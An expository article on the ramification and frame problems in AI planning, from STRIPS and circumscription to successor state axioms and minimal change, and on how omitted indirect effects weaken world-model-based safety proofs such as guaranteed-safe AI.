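# The ramification problem: indirect effects of actions in planning models and in safety proofs about plans

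## Plans, world models and the problem of indirect effects

The ramification problem in artificial intelligence is how to represent the indirect effects of actions. Ginsberg and Smith's *Reasoning About Action II* gives the example of a robot that moves a bookcase. Everything on the shelves moves too, and in its new place the bookcase may cover a heating duct or a picture. A program that reasons about the move has to work out these consequences, because nobody can write them all into the description of "move the bookcase". The problem comes from research on planning, the part of AI concerned with choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Two older, related problems in planning are the frame problem and the qualification problem.

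The ramification problem also matters for safety. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a plan never leads to a bad outcome, but such a proof is about a formal model of the world. If the model leaves out an indirect effect, the plan can do harm even if the proof has no errors.

### States, actions and plans

A planning model describes the world with fluents, or state variables, which are properties that can change over time, such as whether a duct is blocked. A state gives every fluent a value. An action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can carry it out, and effects, which hold afterwards. A planning problem consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* traces this formulation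 to work by Herbert Simon in the 1960s.

The computer scientist Thielscher, in *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing*, puts the arithmetic compactly. Write a state S as a set of facts, each of them a fluent or the negation of a fluent. An action has a condition C (the facts it needs, and then removes) and an effect E (the facts it adds). The agent can act only if S contains all of C, and the new state is

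(S \ C) ∪ E

that is, take S, delete C and add E. Every other fact stays in the set. Planning researchers call this assumption inertia: a fluent keeps its value unless the model gives a reason for it to change.

### A room with two ducts

A room gets its air through two ducts in the floor and becomes stuffy when something blocks both. The example first appeared in Smith and Ginsberg's *Reasoning about action. I* (1988), and Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, added a robot servant who moves the furniture on request. Suppose that the robot plans to put a television on duct 2, and that a plant may or may not be standing on duct 1. (In the original the numbers are the other way round.)

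Three fluents are enough: *blocked1*, *blocked2* and *stuffy*. One state constraint, a formula that must be true in every state, connects them:

stuffy ↔ (blocked1 ∧ blocked2)

In words, the room is stuffy if and only if both ducts are blocked. Three true-or-false fluents have eight combinations, and the constraint rules out four of them. These are the four legal states, with what happens in each if the robot tries to carry out its plan:

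| Duct 1 | Duct 2 | Room | Putting the television on duct 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | fresh | blocks duct 2; room stays fresh |
| blocked | clear | fresh | blocks duct 2; room becomes stuffy |
| clear | blocked | fresh | impossible, duct 2 is occupied |
| blocked | blocked | stuffy | impossible, duct 2 is occupied |

The action's precondition is that duct 2 is clear. The action itself specifies that duct 2 becomes blocked, which is its direct effect. Stuffiness is an indirect effect, or ramification, because it follows from the direct effect through a dependency between fluents. Ginsberg and Smith's version has one more step, because the action only places the television on the duct. One constraint then makes any duct with an object on it blocked, and another makes the room stuffy.

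The safety specification, a statement of what is acceptable, is that the room must never be stuffy. It somewhat resembles a state constraint, but it describes what the people in the room want, and the robot can easily violate it. No action can violate a state constraint, because it describes what the world can be like. If a modeller entered "never stuffy" as a constraint, the bad outcome could not occur in the model, but the real robot would still bring it about.

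To prove the plan safe relative to this model, a verifier follows the plan and checks the specification in each state. With duct 1 clear, the plan leads from the first row of the table to the third, and the room is fresh in both, so the proof is complete. With the plant on duct 1, the plan leads from the second row to the fourth and fails. If the robot does not know whether the plant is there, the verifier must check both starting states and cannot certify the plan. Real models have far too many states to list, so practical verifiers reason about whole sets of states at once, but they must still show that every state the model allows the plan to reach satisfies the specification.

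### The frame, ramification and qualification problems

The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every case. The proof above relies on duct 1 still being clear after the television lands on duct 2, but in ordinary logic this does not follow from a description of the action that mentions only duct 2. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into this problem in 1969 when they tried to prove that a person could look up a telephone number and then call someone. They had to add a separate hypothesis that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up the number. With M actions and N fluents, a modeller would have to write almost M × N such statements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains. For 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, that is nearly 100,000 statements. Formal versions of inertia make it unnecessary to write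 them all out, and the technical problem is now more or less solved.

The ramification problem, which Finger named in 1987, concerns facts that an action changes although its description does not mention them. Thielscher's arithmetic shows how it arises. If the plant starts on duct 1, the state is {blocked1, ¬blocked2, ¬stuffy}, where ¬ means "not". The action deletes ¬blocked2 and adds blocked2. The result is {blocked1, blocked2, ¬stuffy}, in which both ducts are blocked and the air is fresh, one of the four combinations that the constraint forbids. The inertia assumption is right that the plant stays where it was but wrong that the room stays fresh, and a verifier that checked only the specification would pass the plan.

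Repairing the action by hand means adding "and the room becomes stuffy if duct 1 is blocked" to it. The same clause has to go into every action that can put anything on either duct, and a clause for the reverse change into every action that takes something off. Thielscher grants that this is possible in theory, but in practice the number of action descriptions soon becomes unmanageable, and a single new constraint can force the modeller to rewrite all of them. Describing only the direct effects and deriving the rest from the constraint is much less work.

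Deriving indirect effects is also difficult because the constraint does not determine which fact should change. Suppose the plant is on duct 1 and the television is then put on duct 2. The constraint is satisfied if the plant stays and the room becomes stuffy, but also if the plant moves off duct 1, perhaps blown by the ventilation, and the room stays fresh. Ginsberg and Smith's method produced both outcomes. Their model did not include the plant's weight or anything else that could decide between them, so they had the program conclude neither that the plant stays put nor that the room stays fresh. This is tolerable for a safety proof because the verifier then cannot prove that the room is fresh, whereas a method that chose the outcome in which the plant moves would certify an unsafe plan.

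The qualification problem is how to state an action's preconditions without listing everything that could prevent it from succeeding. Ginsberg and Smith trace it to a 1977 paper by McCarthy and repeat his best-known example, a car that will not start because somebody has put a potato in the tailpipe. Our robot needs duct 2 to be clear, but it also needs a charged battery, a firm grip and a floor that will bear its weight, and anyone can extend the list. Some obstacles may be impossible to express in the model's vocabulary.

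The same constraint can produce a ramification in one case and a qualification in another. If a newspaper already lies on duct 2, the rule that two objects cannot share a place might mean that the robot fails, or that the television pushes the newspaper aside. Ginsberg and Smith add that such a constraint does not specify what happens if the robot tries and fails. This is a problem for safety proofs, which usually assume that each action works as described. For example, a television that slips out of the robot's grip may land on either duct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic-based AI, planning formalisms still lack a systematic theory of how actions go wrong.

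### World models and guaranteed-safe AI

These problems, first studied in examples about robots and furniture, also arise in a prominent proposal for making advanced AI safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous system, because testers can miss failures. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers equip AI systems with quantitative guarantees, built from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

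The duct room example has all three parts. The fluents, the action and the stuffiness rule make up the world model, "never stuffy" is the specification, and the state-by-state check is the verifier. The check doesn't depend on where the plan came from, so the planner may be a neural network that nobody understands. The guarantee can be a strict proof or an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification.

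Definition 3.1 of the paper sets three criteria. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier should provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should be a conservative over-approximation, erring towards allowing too many possibilities. A model that allows for the plant being on duct 1 whenever nobody has checked is conservative in this sense, but it will cause the verifier to reject some safe plans.

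The third criterion is about how well the model fits the world, which a verifier cannot check by comparing a plan with the model. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model need not be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use. The duct model can leave out the colour of the walls, but a modeller who leaves that out and keeps duct 1 must already know that duct 1 matters to an action that touches only duct 2. To decide which effects are relevant, somebody has to trace the consequences of each action until they either affect something the specification covers or end.

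This is the ramification problem in a harder form. Ginsberg and Smith knew that blocked ducts make a room stuffy, and wanted an economical way to derive the consequences. Under the third criterion, the modeller also has to discover the dependency. There is little guidance on how to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic-based AI says its author knows of no systematic account of how to choose the fluents for a model. As the encyclopedia also recounts, the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar worry about the frame problem. He asked how a robot could ever determine that it had revised all the beliefs its action affected, if anything might turn out to be relevant.

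How much assurance one can have on this point depends on how one builds the model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the methods from 0 to 5. At level 1 the world model is a trained black-box simulator. At level 3 human experts fully audit a set of probabilistic causal models, and an expert might well notice that the duct model lacks its stuffiness rule. At level 4 a formal proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, meaning roughly that it allows whatever physics allows. That proof would fail without the stuffiness rule, because the model would exclude a stuffy room, which physics allows. One still cannot deduce from the laws of physics whether there is a plant on duct 1, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such facts have to come from observation.

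Models of this quality are still rare. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but warns that they "remain challenging to construct". The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple led a programme along these lines, has changed its plans. ARIA's revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* moves £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to formal tooling because frontier AI has progressed faster than the agency expected. The programme's applied branch was meant to show quantitative guarantees in real physical settings, but it now focuses mainly on cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

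Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complicated for anyone to meet the third criterion. They reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this is about 0.90. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

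The second reply seems right about the assumptions that a modeller writes down. But when a modeller forgets a dependency, inertia makes the model treat the affected fact as unchanged. If the modeller leaves out the stuffiness rule, for example, the model implies that the room's air never changes, and it has no line that an auditor could question. The value of ε has to cover such omissions too, and nobody can work out their probability from the model.

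*Epistemic Traps* (2026) sharpens the complaint by arguing that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the agent's class of world models is fundamentally misspecified. This is true of the verifier alone, but the third criterion, if met, would exclude such a model. The dispute is then over whether anyone can tell that the criterion is met. The paper instead defines a system as safe if every behaviour that persists in its long-run dynamics is safe. Applying this definition still requires a description of the environment, which can lack a stuffiness rule as easily as a world model can.

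## Stating what an action leaves unchanged

The proof that the room stays fresh relies on a non-effect, namely that putting the television on duct 2 leaves duct 1 unchanged. Almost any action has a great many non-effects, and the modeller needs a way to state them.

Since 1969, researchers have handled non-effects by writing out every one, building a convention into the planning program, adding a logical default, or listing the causes of each change. The descriptions these methods require differ greatly in length. For a safety proof, the consequences of a modeller's omission under each method matter at least as much as length.

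### Writing every non-effect out

Most of this work uses the situation calculus, a logical language that John McCarthy introduced for describing a changing world. In the current form of the language, a situation is a history of actions. S0 is the situation before any action, and do(a, s) is the situation after an agent does action a in situation s. Every fluent takes a situation as an argument, so blocked1(S0) means duct 1 is blocked at the start.

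Suppose the robot has four actions. With put1 and put2 it places an object on a duct, and with take1 and take2 it lifts the object off again. Four effect axioms describe them:

blocked1(do(put1, s)), ¬blocked1(do(take1, s))

blocked2(do(put2, s)), ¬blocked2(do(take2, s))

These do not imply that duct 1 is still clear after put2. To make sure of it, the modeller adds a frame axiom, which describes a non-effect:

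¬blocked1(s) → ¬blocked1(do(put2, s))

In words, if duct 1 is clear, it is still clear after the robot puts something on duct 2. The model needs another axiom for the case where duct 1 is blocked and stays blocked. Each of the four actions leaves one duct unchanged, so the model needs eight frame axioms in addition to its four effect axioms. With ten ducts and the same two actions for each, it needs 20 effect axioms and 360 frame axioms.

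In the worst case, A actions and F fluents require about 2 × A × F frame axioms (Brachman and Levesque 2005; Soutchanski, *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, 2025). With 100 actions and 100 fluents, that is 20,000 axioms. The count in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, M × N, is half as large because it allows only one axiom for each pair of action and fluent. Most of the axioms are obvious, such as Brachman and Levesque's example that electing a new Prime Minister of Canada does not change an object's colour.

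Soutchanski notes other difficulties besides length. The modeller must think of every frame axiom, the program must reason efficiently with all of them, and a modeller who extends the model would like to add only the new effects. But forgetting a frame axiom is fairly harmless in a safety proof. Without the axiom about duct 1, the verifier cannot prove that duct 1 stays clear, so it rejects a safe plan. The shorter methods make omissions riskier, to varying degrees.

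False frame axioms do more harm, and they are easy to write. In *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, Schubert (1990) objects to McCarthy and Hayes's hypothesis that the caller still has a telephone after looking up the number. Someone else could take the telephone while the caller reads the phone book.

### The STRIPS rule

At the Stanford Research Institute, Nils Nilsson and Richard Fikes saw how much work frame axioms add to planning. Their group was building Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes from room to room, and their colleague Cordell Green had written a planner that found plans by proving theorems in the situation calculus. The planner needed a frame axiom stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and after every move in a candidate plan it might have to prove again that some box was still in its place.

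*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) took the effects of actions out of the logic. An operator, its term for an action description, has a precondition, a delete list and an add list. The program computes the next state as (S \ C) ∪ E in Thielscher's notation, where C is the delete list and E is the add list. For put2, the delete list contains "duct 2 is clear" and the add list contains "duct 2 is blocked". A model with 100 actions needs 100 operators and no frame axioms. Fikes and Nilsson published the planner in *STRIPS* (1971), and most work on automatic planning used its representation for many years.

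An operator has the same add and delete lists in every state, so it cannot express an effect that depends on the state. For example, put2 makes the room stuffy only if duct 1 is blocked, so the modeller has to split it into one operator for a clear duct 1 and another for a blocked one. An action whose effects depend on k independent conditions can need 2ᵏ operators.

Facts that follow from other facts cause a related problem. If box B1 is next to box B2 and the robot pushes B1 away, "B1 is next to B2" must be deleted, although the operator mentions only the position of B1. Nilsson and Fikes handled this by dividing predicates into primitive ones, such as position, and derived ones. The lists cover the primitive ones. The program records which primitive facts each derived fact depends on and deletes the derived fact when any of them is deleted.

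The rule also depends on assumptions that Fikes and Nilsson (1993) listed in *STRIPS, a retrospective*: only one action occurs at a time, actions are instantaneous, and nothing changes except through the planned actions. They called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and noted that it took many years for anyone to give it a satisfactory formal semantics. When the robot Shakey carried out a plan, the result often differed from what the planner predicted, so they wrote a monitor that checked after each step whether the facts the rest of the plan relied on were true.

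Under this rule, a forgotten effect can lead the verifier to certify an unsafe plan, as with the missing stuffiness rule. The original system offered some protection because a delete list could include facts that were definitely no longer true and facts that only might not be. But the modeller has to think of a doubtful fact to list it.

### Minimising change

The STRIPS rule is a convention of a program, whereas McCarthy wanted to express inertia in logic, so that non-effects would follow from a general principle. This is hard in classical logic, which is monotonic, meaning that a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Inertia has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moving an object does not change its colour unless someone moves it into a pot of paint. Such a rule therefore needs a nonmonotonic logic, in which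 new information can overturn earlier conclusions.

McCarthy's version has one general axiom:

f is true in s ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) → f is true in do(e, s)

AB(f, e, s) means that fact f is abnormal with respect to event e in situation s, that is, something about e stops f from persisting. The axiom is useful only if we can show that most facts are not abnormal. McCarthy did this with circumscription, a method for assuming that a predicate is true of as few things as the axioms allow. A model here is one complete way things could be that satisfies all the axioms. Circumscription keeps only the minimal models, those for which no other model's set of abnormalities is a proper subset of their own. A conclusion follows if it is true in every minimal model.

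This looks like the STRIPS rule in logical form, but it produces the wrong conclusions in a very simple case. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, described a person, whom later writers call Fred, and a gun. Somebody loads the gun, waits, and shoots Fred. Besides the general axiom above, the description has three axioms:

1. Fred is alive in S0.
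2. After a loading event, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when somebody shoots, Fred is dead afterwards, and the fact that he was alive is abnormal with respect to the shot.

No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should stay loaded and Fred should die. Circumscription leaves two minimal models:

| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
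| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | "alive" ends with the shot | "loaded" ends with the wait |

Every model has at least one abnormality. If the gun is loaded at S2, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal for "alive", and if it is not, the wait is abnormal for "loaded". Both models in the table therefore have the fewest abnormalities possible, and neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's.

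Hanks and McDermott explain where the unintended model comes from by building each model one assumption at a time. The intended model comes from starting at S0 and assuming that each fact persists unless something prevents it. Fred survives the loading, the gun stays loaded through the wait, and axiom 3 then forces an abnormality at the shot. The unintended model comes from starting at the end and assuming that "alive" persists through the shot. By axiom 3, the gun was then not loaded at S2, and since it was loaded at S1, it must have become unloaded during the wait. Set inclusion ignores the order in which abnormalities occur, so it cannot favour the model built forward.

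As a result, the logic implies that Fred is alive up to S2, but for S3 it implies only that he is alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in Raymond Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's nonmonotonic logic, and when they replaced the situation calculus with a different formalism for time.

The same problem arises with the ducts. Suppose the robot puts the plant on duct 1, waits, and then puts the television on duct 2, and the modeller writes stuffiness as an effect of put2 whenever duct 1 is blocked. In one minimal model the room becomes stuffy. In another, duct 1 becomes clear during the wait for no reason and the room stays fresh. A verifier that accepts only what is true in every minimal model will correctly reject the plan. However, Reiter held that a default reasoner selects one coherent set of conclusions and works within it until new information forces a revision.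 A verifier built that way could select the conclusions in which the room stays fresh and certify the plan.

Two repairs were already under way in 1986. Yoav Shoham's logic prefers models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which gives the intended answer about Fred. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that the user can specify the order in which it minimises abnormalities. Hanks and McDermott objected that in both cases the modeller must already know which model is right to choose the preference, so the logic adds little. They also noted that later abnormalities are not always preferable, since if several years pass between loading and shooting, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded.

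Researchers also disagree about why the intended model is the natural one. Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) contrasts Shoham's answer, which depends on time order, with the view that the shot gives a reason to doubt that Fred stays alive, while nothing in the model gives a reason to doubt that the gun stays loaded. The second explanation appeals to causes, as do the methods that stay within ordinary logic.

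### Listing the causes of each change

A modeller can ask which actions could have caused a given change, instead of asking what each action leaves unchanged. Andrew Haas proposed this in 1987 for a world with one agent that does one thing at a time. Schubert developed the idea and named the resulting formulas explanation closure axioms, because each one gives the complete set of explanations for one kind of change. In his example, if a robot is holding an object before an action but not after it, the action was putting the object down or dropping it.

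Suppose now that the robot walks across the room with the object. If it no longer held the object at the end, walking would have to be the same action as putting down or dropping, and it is not. So the robot still holds the object. The proof uses only classical logic, with no defaults and no minimal models to choose among. For duct 1 the corresponding axioms are:

¬blocked1(s) ∧ blocked1(do(a, s)) → a = put1

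blocked1(s) ∧ ¬blocked1(do(a, s)) → a = take1

Two such axioms per fluent are enough, so 100 fluents need 200. Each axiom is short if only a few actions can change the fluent. Schubert admits that this is an empirical claim about how people naturally describe a domain and probably has no exact proof.

Closure axioms also handle uncertainty better than minimisation does. In Schubert's example, an object breaks if the robot drops it and it is fragile, but nobody knows whether it is fragile. His closure axiom is that an object breaks only if the robot drops it. After a drop, the axioms correctly leave open whether the object is broken. A method that minimises change would conclude that the object is intact and therefore was not fragile. A verifier that relied on this conclusion could approve a plan that drops a fragile object.

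This approach requires more thought from the modeller. Schubert regards his axiom about breaking as a separate fact about the domain, because no general recipe derives it from the effect axiom. A more realistic model would have to add crushing and striking to the list of causes. The approach also depends on knowing everything that happened. In a room with a man, a robot and a cat, one can prove that the doormat kept its colour if one knows that the only actions were walking and carrying. Schubert doubts that there is any uniform way to decide, given a large body of background knowledge, which agents count and where the situation ends.

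The STRIPS rule updates the facts an action changes and leaves the rest alone, which McDermott had called the "sleeping dog" strategy. Schubert also showed that this strategy is deductively sound when combined with suitable closure axioms. A fact that persists in a STRIPS state can therefore be a theorem, given a true and complete list of causes.

### Successor state axioms

Reiter showed in 1991 how to generate the closure axioms from the effect axioms and combine the two into one formula for each fluent. Soutchanski gives the derivation in lectures that partly reuse Reiter's slides.

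Begin by rewriting the effect axioms for duct 2 so that the action is a variable:

a = put2 → blocked2(do(a, s))

a = take2 → ¬blocked2(do(a, s))

If several actions have the same effect, join them with "or" on the left-hand side. For any fluent F, let γ⁺(a, s) stand for all the conditions under which action a makes F true in this way, and γ⁻(a, s) for all those under which it makes F false:

γ⁺(a, s) → F(do(a, s))

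γ⁻(a, s) → ¬F(do(a, s))

Now assume causal completeness, that is, that these conditions cover every way in which F can change. Written as formulas, the assumption consists of two closure axioms:

¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → γ⁺(a, s)

F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → γ⁻(a, s)

Suppose that F is true after action a. If F was false before, the first closure axiom implies γ⁺. If F was true before, γ⁻ cannot have been satisfied, since it would have made F false. In the other direction, γ⁺ makes F true by the effect axiom, and if F was true and γ⁻ was not satisfied, the second closure axiom rules out a change. Together these give the successor state axiom:

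F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

For duct 2 it becomes:

blocked2(do(a, s)) ↔ a = put2 ∨ (blocked2(s) ∧ a ≠ take2)

In words, duct 2 is blocked after an action if and only if the action put something on it, or it was already blocked and the action did not clear it. The variable a ranges over every action, so this one formula also covers watering the plant and opening the window. The formula has the same structure as the STRIPS update, with γ⁺ as the add list and γ⁻ as the delete list. But γ⁺ and γ⁻ can depend on the current situation, so an action whose effects vary with the situation does not have to be split into several actions.

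Soutchanski counts one successor state axiom per fluent and one precondition axiom per action. For 100 of each that is 200 axioms, against 20,000 frame axioms. The reduction depends on several conditions:

- **Completeness.** The effect axioms must include every cause of change in the fluent. A safety proof takes this over as a premise.
- **Consistency.** No action may satisfy γ⁺ and γ⁻ for the same fluent in the same situation. If one did, the effect axioms would contradict each other, while the successor state axiom on its own would hide the clash by making F true.
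- **Unique names.** Different action names must refer to different actions. Otherwise one could not rule out that put1 is take2 under another name. Stating this takes a number of extra axioms that grows with the square of the number of actions, and the count of 200 leaves them out.
- **Simple actions.** Actions must be deterministic and happen one at a time, and the model does not represent how long they take.
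- **No hidden indirect effects.** The modeller must already have worked these out and written them into the effect axioms.

Reiter included the word "sometimes" in the title of his 1991 paper because his method does not cover every action. For example, it excludes tossing a coin, since the action does not determine which side comes up.

Within those limits, the axioms are convenient for a verifier because they allow a technique called regression. To find out whether something is true at the end of a plan, the verifier replaces each fluent with the right-hand side of its successor state axiom, which removes the last action. Repeating this step removes the other actions until the question is only about S0. Fiora Pirri and Reiter proved in 1999 that this question has the same answer as the original one.

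Take the plan that consists of put2 alone. The room becomes stuffy if this formula is true:

blocked1(do(put2, S0)) ∧ blocked2(do(put2, S0))

By the axiom for duct 1, only put1 and take1 can change blocked1, so after put2 the left half reduces to blocked1(S0). The right half is true because put2 blocks duct 2. This leaves blocked1(S0), so the plan is safe exactly when duct 1 is clear at the start. The verifier reaches the same answer as the state-by-state check without listing any states.

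The effect of forgetting something is easier to see here than in STRIPS. If a modeller includes the fluent *stuffy* but never writes down anything that changes it, γ⁺ and γ⁻ are empty and the axiom is:

stuffy(do(a, s)) ↔ stuffy(s)

The sentence is false, but a reviewer can read and reject it, while a STRIPS model with the same omission has no corresponding line to check.

Lormand objects that Reiter avoids huge numbers of frame axioms only "at the cost of using hugely and implausibly bold axioms", such as the assumption that one knows all possible causes of an effect. The objection is fair, although for a fixed list of actions the full set of frame axioms would commit the modeller to just as much. A successor state axiom is bolder because it applies to every action, including those nobody has thought of yet.

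According to *Explaining Explanation Closure* (1996), which compares Schubert's and Reiter's approaches, Schubert's closure axioms have to be written by hand, and he saw little chance of automating this. Reiter's method generates them for a restricted class of problems. In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, Schubert called Reiter's extension "elegant and useful". Automation seems worth having for a model with hundreds of fluents, but where an outcome is uncertain, as with the dropped vase, a weaker axiom written by hand may describe it more accurately.

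### Whether the frame problem is solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem more or less solved. Its standard for a full solution goes beyond Reiter's 1991 method to include simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects, but it judges the available solutions adequate for research in logic-based AI.

Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, which is about how much one has to write, from the inferential frame problem, which is about how much a program has to compute. He credits successor state axioms with solving the first. But if a program applies every successor state axiom at every step, a plan of 50 actions in a model with 100 fluents takes 5,000 evaluations, and most of them only copy an old value. His fluent calculus updates the state as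 a whole, so unchanged facts need no computation.

Philosophers have mostly been concerned with a different problem. Fodor asked how a robot could know that it had revised every belief its action affected, which is a question about knowledge that a better notation does not answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The action moves the cup but not the teapot, and it also moves any spoon resting in the cup. A robot that follows the sleeping dog strategy updates its beliefs about the cup and the cupboard but not the spoon, because its goal did not involve a spoon.

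Limiting a robot to relevant facts is hard because relevance depends on its task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that it can now fill the cup, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now bare. A programmer could add rules for recognising the task, but Hubert Dreyfus argued that those rules would need a wider context to interpret them, and so on without end. Fast search does not solve the problem either, because although a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, somebody has to suspect that they bear on the question.

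McDermott answered that people, such as novice chess players, also fail to foresee the consequences of their actions, so there is no reason to demand perfection from a robot. Fodor replied that this leaves open where a limited reasoner should stop looking for consequences. McDermott's answer seems good enough for a household robot, but less so if the robot's plan comes with a proof of safety, because the proof is meant to be more reliable than a person's best guess.

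Fodor also questioned whether inertia is justified. People accept it because most things stay the same when an action happens, but whether that is true depends on which properties one counts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. Turning off the refrigerator then changes a property of every particle in the universe. A single successor state axiom can represent this change. But inertia is a sensible default only if the fluents are well chosen, and a formalism for inertia provides no way to choose them.

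Many AI researchers deny that any of this is the frame problem. Lormand reports that McDermott and Hayes protested that the wider issues are unrelated to the original problem. Schubert remarks that Fodor seems to expect a genuine solution to also supply the right choice of fluents and actions, while most AI researchers take a more practical view. According to the encyclopedia, the philosophers' objections do not affect engineers who want only useful programs, not human-level intelligence.

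That immunity depends on the size of the domain. The designer of a chess program knows every property that can matter before the first move, and the same is nearly true in the example of two ducts and a television. Someone writing a safety proof for a system that acts among people, machines and weather has no such list. Reiter's method works on any list the modeller supplies, but it treats a property missing from the list as irrelevant.

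## Deriving indirect effects from constraints between variables

A successor state axiom for *stuffy* has to cover every action that can make the room stuffy, so the modeller must work out the indirect effects before writing it. The first general method for ramifications was meant to remove that work. The modeller writes only the direct effects and the state constraints. The program then chooses the state that satisfies both and differs least from the current one. Researchers call this minimal change.

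### The nearest legal state

Ginsberg and Smith applied the idea to a list of formulas that describes the world. The program adds the action's direct effects to the list and then deletes as few old formulas as it can to make the list consistent again. It cannot delete state constraints. In their example, a robot moves a television from a bookcase to a table, and anything on the table hides a picture. The program deletes "the television is on the bottom shelf", because an object can be in only one place, and "the picture is not obscured". The description of the move therefore does not have to list hiding the picture as an effect.

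Winslett found that the result depends on how the modeller phrases the list. Suppose a newspaper lies on duct 2 and the robot moves the television to duct 1. If the list includes "the room is not stuffy", the method gives two outcomes, one with fresh air and one without. If the modeller leaves that line out because it follows from the others, only the stuffy outcome remains. The method can also produce a false conclusion. Suppose the owner asks for the television to be on either duct, then on duct 1, and then off duct 1. The old formula "on duct 1 or on duct 2" is still in the list, so the method derives that the television is on duct 2, when it could just as well be on the floor.

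Winslett therefore measured change between states instead of between lists of formulas. Given a present state S and a direct effect E, a state S′ is a possible next state if

1. E and all the state constraints are true in S′, and
2. no other state that meets condition 1 changes only some of the fluents that S′ changes and no others.

If the program does not know the present state, it does this for every state the world might be in and collects the results.

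With the plant on duct 1, S is {blocked1, ¬blocked2, ¬stuffy}, and putting the television on duct 2 has the direct effect blocked2. Two of the four legal states have duct 2 blocked:

| Next state | Fluents that change | What happens in the room |
|---|---|---|
| blocked1, blocked2, stuffy | blocked2, stuffy | the plant stays and the air becomes stuffy |
| ¬blocked1, blocked2, ¬stuffy | blocked2, blocked1 | the plant leaves duct 1 and the air stays fresh |

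Neither set of changes contains the other, so both states qualify. Counting the changes does not break the tie, and in a richer model it could make a program less likely to predict a harm the more consequences that harm has. If stuffy air also set off an alarm and the alarm woke a sleeper, the stuffy outcome would have four changes against two, and a program that counted would predict that the plant moves instead.

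### What two outcomes do to a planner and to a verifier

A planner that accepts any possible next state will put the television on duct 2 and predict that the room will have fresh air. It may also produce strange plans, such as putting a television on duct 2 to clear duct 1.

A cautious verifier, which requires the specification to hold in every possible next state, rightly rejects the television plan, but the same caution leads it to reject good plans. In one of Winslett's examples, the television is on one duct and a bird cage on the other, a newspaper and a magazine lie on the floor, and the room is stuffy. The obvious remedy is to move the television to the floor. Minimal change gives six possible next states, and in four of them the room is still stuffy because the newspaper or the magazine has moved onto an empty duct. The method treats stuffiness as a fact to preserve, so a state in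 which the newspaper moves and the room stays stuffy is as acceptable as one in which the newspaper stays put. Adding detail to the model made its predictions worse, since the three-fluent model of the ducts, which has no newspaper, gives only the correct outcome for this remedy.

The verifier also needs a rule for which facts to keep when an action has several possible outcomes. Ginsberg and Smith kept only the facts that all the outcomes share. With one television this loses little information, since the constraint still links the air to duct 1. Winslett objects that over a series of actions the program loses more and more information, until it can't prove things that are plainly true. She keeps the whole set of possible states instead, which is more accurate but can take a lot of computation. With two outcomes at each step, a ten-step plan may leave 1,024 states to check. In 1988 she knew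 of algorithms only for special cases.

### Why the constraint cannot choose

The part of the constraint that matters here is

blocked1 ∧ blocked2 → stuffy

In words, if both ducts are blocked, the room is stuffy. It is logically equivalent to

blocked2 ∧ ¬stuffy → ¬blocked1

In words, if duct 2 is blocked and the air is fresh, duct 1 is clear. Both formulas rule out having two blocked ducts and fresh air, so a program that has one formula also has the other.

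The second formula is true and useful. Someone who sees the television on duct 2 and finds the air fresh can conclude that duct 1 is clear without looking at it. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) calls this evidential information and says that it misleads a program that uses it to predict effects. The program then predicts that duct 1 becomes clear so that the air stays fresh.

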